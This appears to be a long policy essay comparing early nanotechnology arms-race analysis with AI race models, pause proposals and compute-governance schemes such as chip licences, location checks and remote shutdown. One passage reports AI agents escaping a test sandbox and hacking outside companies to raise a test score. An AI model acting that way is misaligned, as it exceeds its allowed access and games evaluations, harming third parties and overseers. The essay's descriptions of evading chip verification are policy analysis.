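Gubrud's argument soon reached Nick Bostrom, who became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly die out, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war, and a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. Bostrom cited Gubrud for the claim that molecular manufacturing would make both arms races and crises less stable than nuclear weapons had. In his entry on superintelligence, he described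 a mistake in the machine's goals but did not suggest that a race might make such a mistake more likely.

CRN had no part in this, since Bostrom's paper came out before CRN began. But several people who wrote about AI, including Bostrom, later took part in CRN's Task Force. His essay *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) mentions the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb before Hitler and the American response to Sputnik. He advises people who study nanotechnology to be modest in their predictions and to consider the balance of power and what other technologies might follow. The essay makes no argument about an AI race.

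J. Storrs Hall came closer in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006). He estimated that a million dollars would already buy enough computing power for a human-level machine if programmers found clever enough methods. He thought a program that could learn and extend itself might appear within a decade, and that runaway AI was "quite possibly the first of the 'big' problems to hit", because it did not require molecular manufacturing.

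Hall expected companies to build the first such AI, probably to manage their own business. He thought they would likely program it to compete first and worry about ethics later, if at all. It might also find ways around the rules they gave it, as people and corporations already do. He proposed keeping AIs under the supervision of institutions that answer to the public, and watching them so closely that behaving well would be easier than pretending to.

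Hall's essay is the closest of the Task Force essays on AI to today's concern that competition makes AI less safe. The companies it describes want a ruthless AI manager because it would make money. Current writers worry more that companies will skip precautions to finish first.

Michael Vassar, who wrote the Task Force essay *Corporate Cornucopia* about nanofactories, later worked in AI. According to Edge's *Michael Vassar*, he was president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, until January 2012. His career shows that the two subjects attracted some of the same people, but it is much weaker evidence that CRN's arguments influenced the study of AI.

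CRN's founders also wrote a chapter, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The chapter has sections on economic disruption, environmental damage and "Radically enhanced intelligences". CRN listed such intelligences among the dangers of molecular manufacturing, whereas Gubrud and Hall thought AI could be dangerous without it.

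The same book contains a chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical study of an AI race, cites Yudkowsky's chapter. None of its seven references is to Gubrud or CRN, although Bostrom had cited Gubrud and edited CRN's chapter.

Later papers on AI races seldom seem to cite either of them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, along with research on how states bargain in a crisis, so at least one recent paper on AI still refers to the nanotechnology literature. CRN belonged to the small community that first discussed these dangers, but there is little evidence that it shaped that community's thinking about AI races.

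### A race to skimp on safety

Armstrong and colleagues wanted to know how careful competing teams would be if the first powerful AI gave its builders an enormous advantage. Their model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
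- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In one scenario, no team knows how capable it or any other team is. They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

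If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains seε/μ. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that value is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

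If two bitter enemies, with e = 1 and μ = 1, both began with a safety level of 0.8, each would gain 0.8ε and lose only 0.5ε by cutting safety by a small amount ε. Both would keep cutting until they reached 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Neither wants this, but neither would do better by being more careful alone.

The formulas also cover teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. With μ still at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

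| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case. So does a higher μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, because a team gains little by cutting corners if capability mostly decides the race. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

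Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second-place team. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1.

The percentages are illustrative because nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. The model also leaves out regulators, customers and the chance to learn from smaller accidents, all of which might make a company more careful.

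### What a lead does

The disaster in the nanofactory race is a war that somebody chooses to start, fought with self-copying machines and weapons that work as their builders intend, whereas the disaster in the AI model is an accident that the winner wanted to avoid, and nobody attacks anyone. CRN had ranked accidents such as grey goo low on its list of dangers.

The two arguments therefore differ on the effect of a long lead. In the AI model, a long lead lets the winner be careful when the teams know one another's capabilities. In a nanofactory race, a long lead might let one country disarm another, which tempts the leader to attack and frightens the others. Helping a careful leader stay ahead would therefore make sense in the AI model but could provoke a war in the nanofactory race.

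AI that is useful for both business and war would create both problems. A lead long enough to allow an extra year of safety work would also be long enough to frighten rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) combines these worries, warning that the prospect of very fast progress could set off an arms race and a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. It also warns that the winner might dominate other countries and that humanity might lose control of AI in the rush. In 2003, Phoenix had also warned of one power ruling the world, but loss of control was not part of his case for a nanofactory arms race.

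CRN's analysis and the AI model are more alike in their remedies. Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging projects, sharing discoveries and building trust, much as CRN wanted a single international programme. In the model, if enmity is 1 and no team knows its own or any other team's capability, merging five teams into two would reduce the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent. A single team would have no reason to skimp on safety, but it would have the power that made a worldwide administration worrying.

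Gubrud and the AI model seem to disagree about secrecy. Gubrud wanted countries to let others monitor them, while the model suggests that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, so there is no agreement for monitoring to enforce. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. In a later model by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies choose how fast to go while sharing the same risk of disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a slower pace is harder to maintain in this model if the companies can hide their capabilities. Openness is probably more useful once there is an agreement to check.

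### Does everyone have to race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why a shared danger might not make competitors slow down. Suppose that the first very powerful AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, no matter who builds it. A country that stays out of the race still faces that 10 per cent, because its rival builds the AI instead. Since the risk is the same whether or not the country races, only the advantage of being first affects its choice.

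Treder had defended building nanofactories in much the same way. The argument depends on the rival going ahead regardless and being no more careful when it faces less competition. Suppose instead that the risk is 10 per cent if both countries race and 2 per cent if both go slowly. Suppose also that one country's restraint has a 50 per cent chance of persuading its rival to slow down, and that the risk stays at 10 per cent if the rival isn't persuaded. Restraint then lowers the overall risk to 6 per cent.

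Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, challenged the argument by questioning whether racing is in a country's own interest. They described the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. They objected that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that speed leaves less time for precautions and for society to adapt.

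The answer also depends on how dangerous people think AI is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. This offers some hope, but competitors who all underestimated the risk would keep racing. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

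Real people may not behave like the teams in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game for two players. Unsafe moves brought larger immediate rewards and moved a player ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if that player won or tied. Players who fell behind made more unsafe moves. This fits the model in which weak teams gamble, and it suggests that a company that is falling behind may need closer watching than the leader. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

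### Why a race began over AI

In 1997 Gubrud wrote that no country could be ahead in developing assemblers "because there isn't any race and no one is even close". He expected a race to begin when assemblers seemed about five years' work away. Until then, he thought, scepticism would probably prevail and researchers would have to keep producing immediate benefits to get money. He was right about this, as molecular manufacturing had few intermediate products to sell and by 2014 had almost no funding.

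AI companies could sell their early products, because a language model can write useful code or answer questions without matching a human researcher. The income helps to pay for better models. The AI race therefore developed through commercial competition, without any government having to believe in a distant military advantage. Hall and Vassar had both expected companies to play a large part.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites this as a sign that many Americans believed a race had already begun. In one of CRN's scenarios, an American president announces a "NanoManhattan Project" for much the same reason.

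CRN's main fear, that an arms race would lead to war, applies only partly to AI because companies lead the AI race. An AI company has no army and usually wants its rivals' customers, so it is much more likely to cut corners on safety than to attack them. War becomes a serious danger once governments think the race will decide which of them is stronger.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

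In 2014 Phoenix feared that a country might attack another's technology to stop it developing a nanofactory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using a similar threat to keep the peace. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under the proposal, no country would try to dominate the world through AI because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks, and could bomb data centres as a last resort.

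The threat is more believable against AI than it would have been against nanofactory research, because a nanofactory project would be much easier to hide. Training a leading AI model takes large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and other countries can find them.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in a 2025 commentary. The comparison is doubtful because nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a training run was an ordinary commercial product or a bid for world power. It would also have to expect nuclear retaliation if it bombed a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

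Sabotage might also achieve little. Companies can repair a data centre or move the work elsewhere, and better methods may let them train a dangerous model on fewer computers. The threat of a few months' delay deters a country much less than the threat of losing its cities.

In Gubrud's terms, the threat of sabotage might improve arms-race stability, because a country that surged ahead would invite sabotage and so gain less. But it could damage crisis stability. A government that suspected its rival was close to success would have a strong reason to act before it was sure, and the rival would have a reason to hide its progress. The plan therefore works best if countries can see one another's projects clearly and have agreed in advance what they will tolerate. Countries that met both conditions might be able to agree on limits directly, though the threat could help to enforce them.

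### Slowing down together

In June 2026, Anthropic, one of the companies competing in the AI race, called for a worldwide agreement to temporarily pause or slow the development of new leading models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The company thought AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight.

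An incident at OpenAI in July made the danger easier to imagine. The company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paused the company's model training and later said it might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

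A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, including some from senior executives. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its description of companies and countries under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

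This is much like CRN's request that governments build an administration before they needed it. The letter is about automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI, the closest thing in the field to a factory that builds factories. But a nanofactory makes more copies of a machine whose abilities stay the same, while automated research is supposed to improve the abilities themselves. The pace of automated research would be harder to calculate, because nobody knows how quickly good ideas would run out or how long researchers would have to wait for computers and experiments.

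In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of three American state AI safety laws asked the companies to act at once by adopting a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. An agreement among companies would be much easier to achieve than CRN's worldwide administration, since only a few companies build the most advanced models. But it would not bind a company that refused to join, or a government with its own programme.

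A pause would have been far more damaging in the race that CRN feared than in the AI race. Even if nanofactories took five days to double in number, a country that waited six weeks would end up with about one factory for every 340 its rival had. An AI company does not fall behind nearly that fast, so it can still pause briefly without losing too much ground. If AI begins to speed up its own development sharply, each week of waiting will set a company back further than it does now, and companies will find it harder to agree to wait.

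## How the restricted nanofactory compares with controls on AI chips

An agreement to slow AI development would need a way to catch cheats. Software is easy to hide, so most proposals concentrate on the chips that run it. Companies train their leading models on thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, so a government that can track or limit the chips has some control over the models. Steering AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing power, or compute, that chips supply is called compute governance.

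CRN wanted to control nanofactories by building the controls into the machines. Several proposals for AI chips resemble parts of this scheme, and some are much closer to working than CRN's ever was.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other things that go into AI:

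- It is detectable. Large-scale AI work needs big data centres that use a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. Someone who gives away a file still has it, but two people cannot use the same computing power at once, and the owner of a chip can disconnect everyone else.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they work.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced chips to order. It depends on machines that only one company, ASML, produces.

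Algorithms do badly on most of these measures. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Skilled people are hard to count and have civil liberties, so governments cannot ration them as they would chips.

Governments already base some AI rules on computing power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers who use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model. But developers supply the figures for their own training runs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

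### Checking a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors might check. A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which change throughout training. The scheme uses them as evidence:

1. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and some intermediate weights.
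3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the developer produces the matching transcript, and the two sides check that training from it really would give those weights. Cryptography keeps the model and the data secret.
4. Countries that make chips keep track of them all, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

Random sampling lets inspectors check only a small share of a company's chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who pick 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000, though they detect the run only if a chip they pick also holds a snapshot from it. Sampling is much less likely to catch smaller runs. If the company uses only 100 chips, the chance of picking at least one of them falls to 26 per cent.

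Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, and many lacked the necessary security features. Three years later, Ansari still rated this kind of proof as needing research.

Other researchers have looked for evidence that does not depend on trusting the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic into and out of a group of chips, so inspectors could later compare it with the operator's declarations. Another possible source of evidence is the electricity a chip uses. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher recorded the current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew while it trained models, ran finished ones and did unrelated work. Some of the training was hidden inside work declared as serving users.

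Rival countries might prefer such methods because inspectors could bring their own meters. But an experiment on one chip in a laboratory doesn't show that they would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips whose owner wants to cheat. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperated, but that nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Even 95 per cent is not very good, because if the software were wrong about 5 per cent of harmless jobs, a data centre that ran 10,000 of them would set off 500 false alarms.

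### The two schemes side by side

The people who work on compute governance probably did not get these ideas from CRN. They mostly cite nuclear precedents. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, and Shavit's model is the inspection system under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on arms control research, much of it also about nuclear weapons. The nearest link to CRN is slight. Sastry and colleagues cite a paper on a different subject co-written by Bostrom, who had edited CRN's 2008 chapter. Without better evidence of influence, it looks as if the two groups borrowed separately from cryptography and nuclear arms control.

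Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms for controlling chips by how close they are to being used. The table lists the main ones next to the parts of CRN's scheme.

| Restricted nanofactory | Equivalent for AI chips | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller gives permission for each product | Cloud companies decide who may use their chips | In use |
| | Chips need a renewable licence to keep working | Proposed, with detailed designs |
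| | Several parties must approve a large training run | Proposed |
| Factory checks the signature on a design | Chip proves what software it is running | On sale for business security; research needed for checking training |
| Factory reports what it makes | Cloud companies keep usage records | In use |
| | Chip keeps a tamper-proof count of its operations | Research |
| Cable shows where the factory is | Chip answers timed signals from known places | Prototype |
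| Blocks have a minimum size | Chips cannot link up in large numbers | Proposed |
| Operators can shut factories down | Regulators can disable chips | Proposed, with detailed designs |

### Permission and proof

The nearest working equivalent of CRN's controller is a cloud company, which rents out computing power. It knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and it can suspend an account at any time. But a customer who loses access can go to another company or country, and a cloud company has no control over people who own their chips.

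A licence inside the chip would close that gap. Sastry and colleagues describe an extra processor on the chip that holds a signed digital certificate, which a regulator renews periodically. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops. In a version that Ansari takes from RAND, the chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already uses a similar approach commercially, selling processors with features that customers can unlock later. It is unproven whether such a licence could stop a government with a well-equipped laboratory from getting round it.

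Such a licence is less specific than the permission CRN proposed. The nanofactory's controller would approve a particular product, such as a water pump, while a chip licence would typically cover a period of time or an amount of computing, regardless of what the chip was used for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that international agreements could eventually reserve advanced chips for developers who follow safety standards. CRN had similarly hoped that people would accept a lock in return for a very useful machine.

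Sastry and colleagues also consider requiring several parties to approve each large training run. The chips would start only when all of them had signed, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. CRN's scheme had no such protection against a corrupt official who approved a weapon. But requiring every signature would let any party block a run. If five parties each independently refused one run in ten, only about 59 per cent of runs would go ahead. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme cases.

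CRN's signed designs are most like attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. Nvidia's H100 can do this using secret keys that the manufacturer builds into it, and cloud customers use the feature to protect their data. Like a signature, an attestation can prove that a file is the expected one but not that it is safe. Attestation also still works better for a job on a single chip than for a training run spread over thousands.

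CRN's minimum block size was meant to keep designers from working with single molecules, whereas some proposals for AI chips would set a maximum on the size of a group. People could do what they liked with a small group of chips, which would communicate quickly with each other but very slowly with chips outside the group. This would keep people from linking enough chips to train a leading model. Nobody has built chips with this limit, and it may come too late. Start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on chips on different continents connected by the ordinary internet. The leading models are much larger, but the trend suggests that slow connections will become less of an obstacle.

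### Finding out where a chip is

Location checks are the part of the scheme closest to becoming law. They rely on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. The server times the exchange. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. If a server there gets an answer within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

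A chip can appear farther away than it is by answering late, but it can't appear nearer because it can't answer early. The weak point is the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that if somebody extracts it, a different machine can answer in the chip's place. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

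*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rough prototype of the method already works on the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald expected the method to be highly effective, but it reveals little about chips that are still in a lorry or a warehouse. CRN's factory would similarly have revealed little before anyone plugged it in.

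Inspectors can also visit, but people can fool them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking chips' locations continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. That would also reduce the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. Its resources are "extremely constrained", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

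### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The bill would require companies such as Nvidia to include location technology in AI chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025).

Later drafts are looser. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four ways to comply: regular on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, timed location checks, or another method that the Secretary of Commerce accepts. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The blogger Rehman objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the audits need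 only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice.

The chip industry has resisted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's own representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, "yeah, of course we can do this", by his account. Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but the company would not say whether it could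 prevent smuggling.

The act had not become law by the beginning of December 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. One of its sponsors, Huizenga (2026), offered a version as an amendment to the House bill in June. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate bill would probably include it and two other chip measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip bills for the final package on 3 December. The act's prospects were good, but the final text was still being negotiated.

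### Switching chips off

Under CRN's proposal, operators could have shut down every nanofactory of a model with a known flaw. Foster originally wanted a similar control for chips. Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The act kept only the tracking. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, answers Nvidia's demand for "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" by citing a clause that bars reading the act as requiring any of the three.

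Engineers have nevertheless designed such switches. One proposal that Ansari describes would put about 10,000 security circuits on each chip, each of which would control an essential function and stop it when the licence ran out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Anyone trying to get around the licence would have to defeat a great many of them. Another design puts the chip and a supervising processor in a sealed case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it, much as CRN's factory would have disabled itself.

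The political objections are more serious than the cost. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system pursuing its own goals, might learn to use the switch. Few countries would want to run their hospitals and banks on chips that Washington could turn off. Ansari mentions proposals to require the consent of several governments, but says nobody has worked one out in detail. CRN's remote shutdown raised the same problem.

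### Chips cannot copy themselves

CRN needed an almost perfect lock because one unrestricted nanofactory could make more. Chips can't copy themselves, so thieves who steal a thousand still have only a thousand a month later, and they would need far more to train a leading model from scratch. Controls on chips can therefore do a lot of good even if they sometimes fail. Avellar and Grunewald ask only that a method make evasion more costly. Ansari thinks governments should aim for chips that show signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than chips that nobody can ever open.

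The nanofactory would have had some of Sastry and colleagues' four properties, but only briefly. Supply would have been highly concentrated in one international programme until the first unrestricted copy left its control. Advanced chips still come from a handful of plants that cost billions of dollars and take years to build. That concentration could also fade, since export controls give China a strong reason to develop its own industry, but this would take years.

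Controls on chips also don't have to monitor ordinary people, whereas CRN's controller would have known what each household made. Shavit's scheme covers only the specialised chips in data centres. There are far fewer data centres than households, and most belong to large companies that already keep records. Shavit thought that policing personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", and Sastry and colleagues also recommend exempting small-scale computing.

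### Dangerous work looks like harmless work

CRN's reviewers would have examined each product's design before the factory built it, even if they could not predict how the owner would use it. A regulator inspecting a training run would see much less. Shavit points out that training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data.

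Even with the code and the data, developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a regulator might approve a training run in good faith and get a dangerous model. Shavit therefore included tests of the finished model among the things inspectors could check. The amount of compute is only a rough guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins and took much less compute than the large general models. A specialised model could be dangerous in a field such as biology.

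Most research on verification does not address which work a treaty should allow. The proposal to record a cluster's traffic, for example, deals with whether operators have declared all their work honestly. CRN's scheme also left open what should be allowed.

### The models are what people can copy

CRN's plan depended on the fact that a nanofactory can copy itself but most of its products cannot. AI reverses this, because a chip cannot copy itself but anyone who has a trained model can copy it in minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on an inexpensive one-terabyte drive.

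Training also takes far more compute than running a single copy. Sastry and colleagues note that a small number of chips can run a copy, so it is very hard to find every place where a particular model is in use. Shavit accepts that if someone breaks the rules and trains a dangerous model, people can then copy it undetected, and treats this problem as outside the scheme. Controls on training therefore have to work before the model exists. After that, protecting it depends mostly on computer security, which raises a concern similar to CRN's fear of a single escape.

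A stolen model is still less dangerous than an escaped nanofactory in one respect, because a thief can run only as many copies at once as his chips allow. A government that tracks large collections of chips could therefore keep criminals from running a stolen model at enormous scale. It could do little about a model that was dangerous even with few copies running, such as one that could design a new disease for a single user.

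### Doing more with fewer chips

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that these improvements make training about six times as efficient each year, so existing chips effectively double in power about every four and a half months. That is much slower than a nanofactory that doubles every 12 hours, but still fast compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

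Suppose that a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that each chip manages 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100. If the improvement continued at the same rate, a company that wanted an equally capable model would need fewer chips each year:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁵ | 5,400 |
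| 2 | 2.8×10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 4.6×10²³ | 150 |

With their servers, 150 chips would use about 200 kilowatts, roughly the heat Phoenix expected from one nanofactory, so nobody would be able to identify them from a satellite.

Sastry and colleagues knew of this trend in 2024. They argued that a given ability gets cheaper every year, but the most capable models may still need more compute than almost anyone has. Regulators could then keep watching the few companies that build those models. This helps with new dangers and gives everyone else some time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap. It helps less if a certain level of ability is dangerous even when better models exist.

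Frontier models may need less compute than regulators assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Ansari mentions a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, but a rule with the higher threshold would have missed most of those models. Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, so training compute is harder for outsiders to measure than the number of chips in a building.

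Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for the experiments that lead to better methods as well as for training. A country with few chips would find fewer improvements itself, though it could use any that others published or its spies obtained. Limits on a developer's total stock of chips should therefore stay effective longer than thresholds for a single training run.

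The longer new hardware takes to deploy, the more this trend weakens the controls that depend on it. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 19,000 over the shortest total time, five and a half years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that companies could fit existing chips with a sealed case and a supervising processor in two to three years, when the factor would be between 36 and 216. Location checks could start even sooner, because many chips already in use would need only new software.
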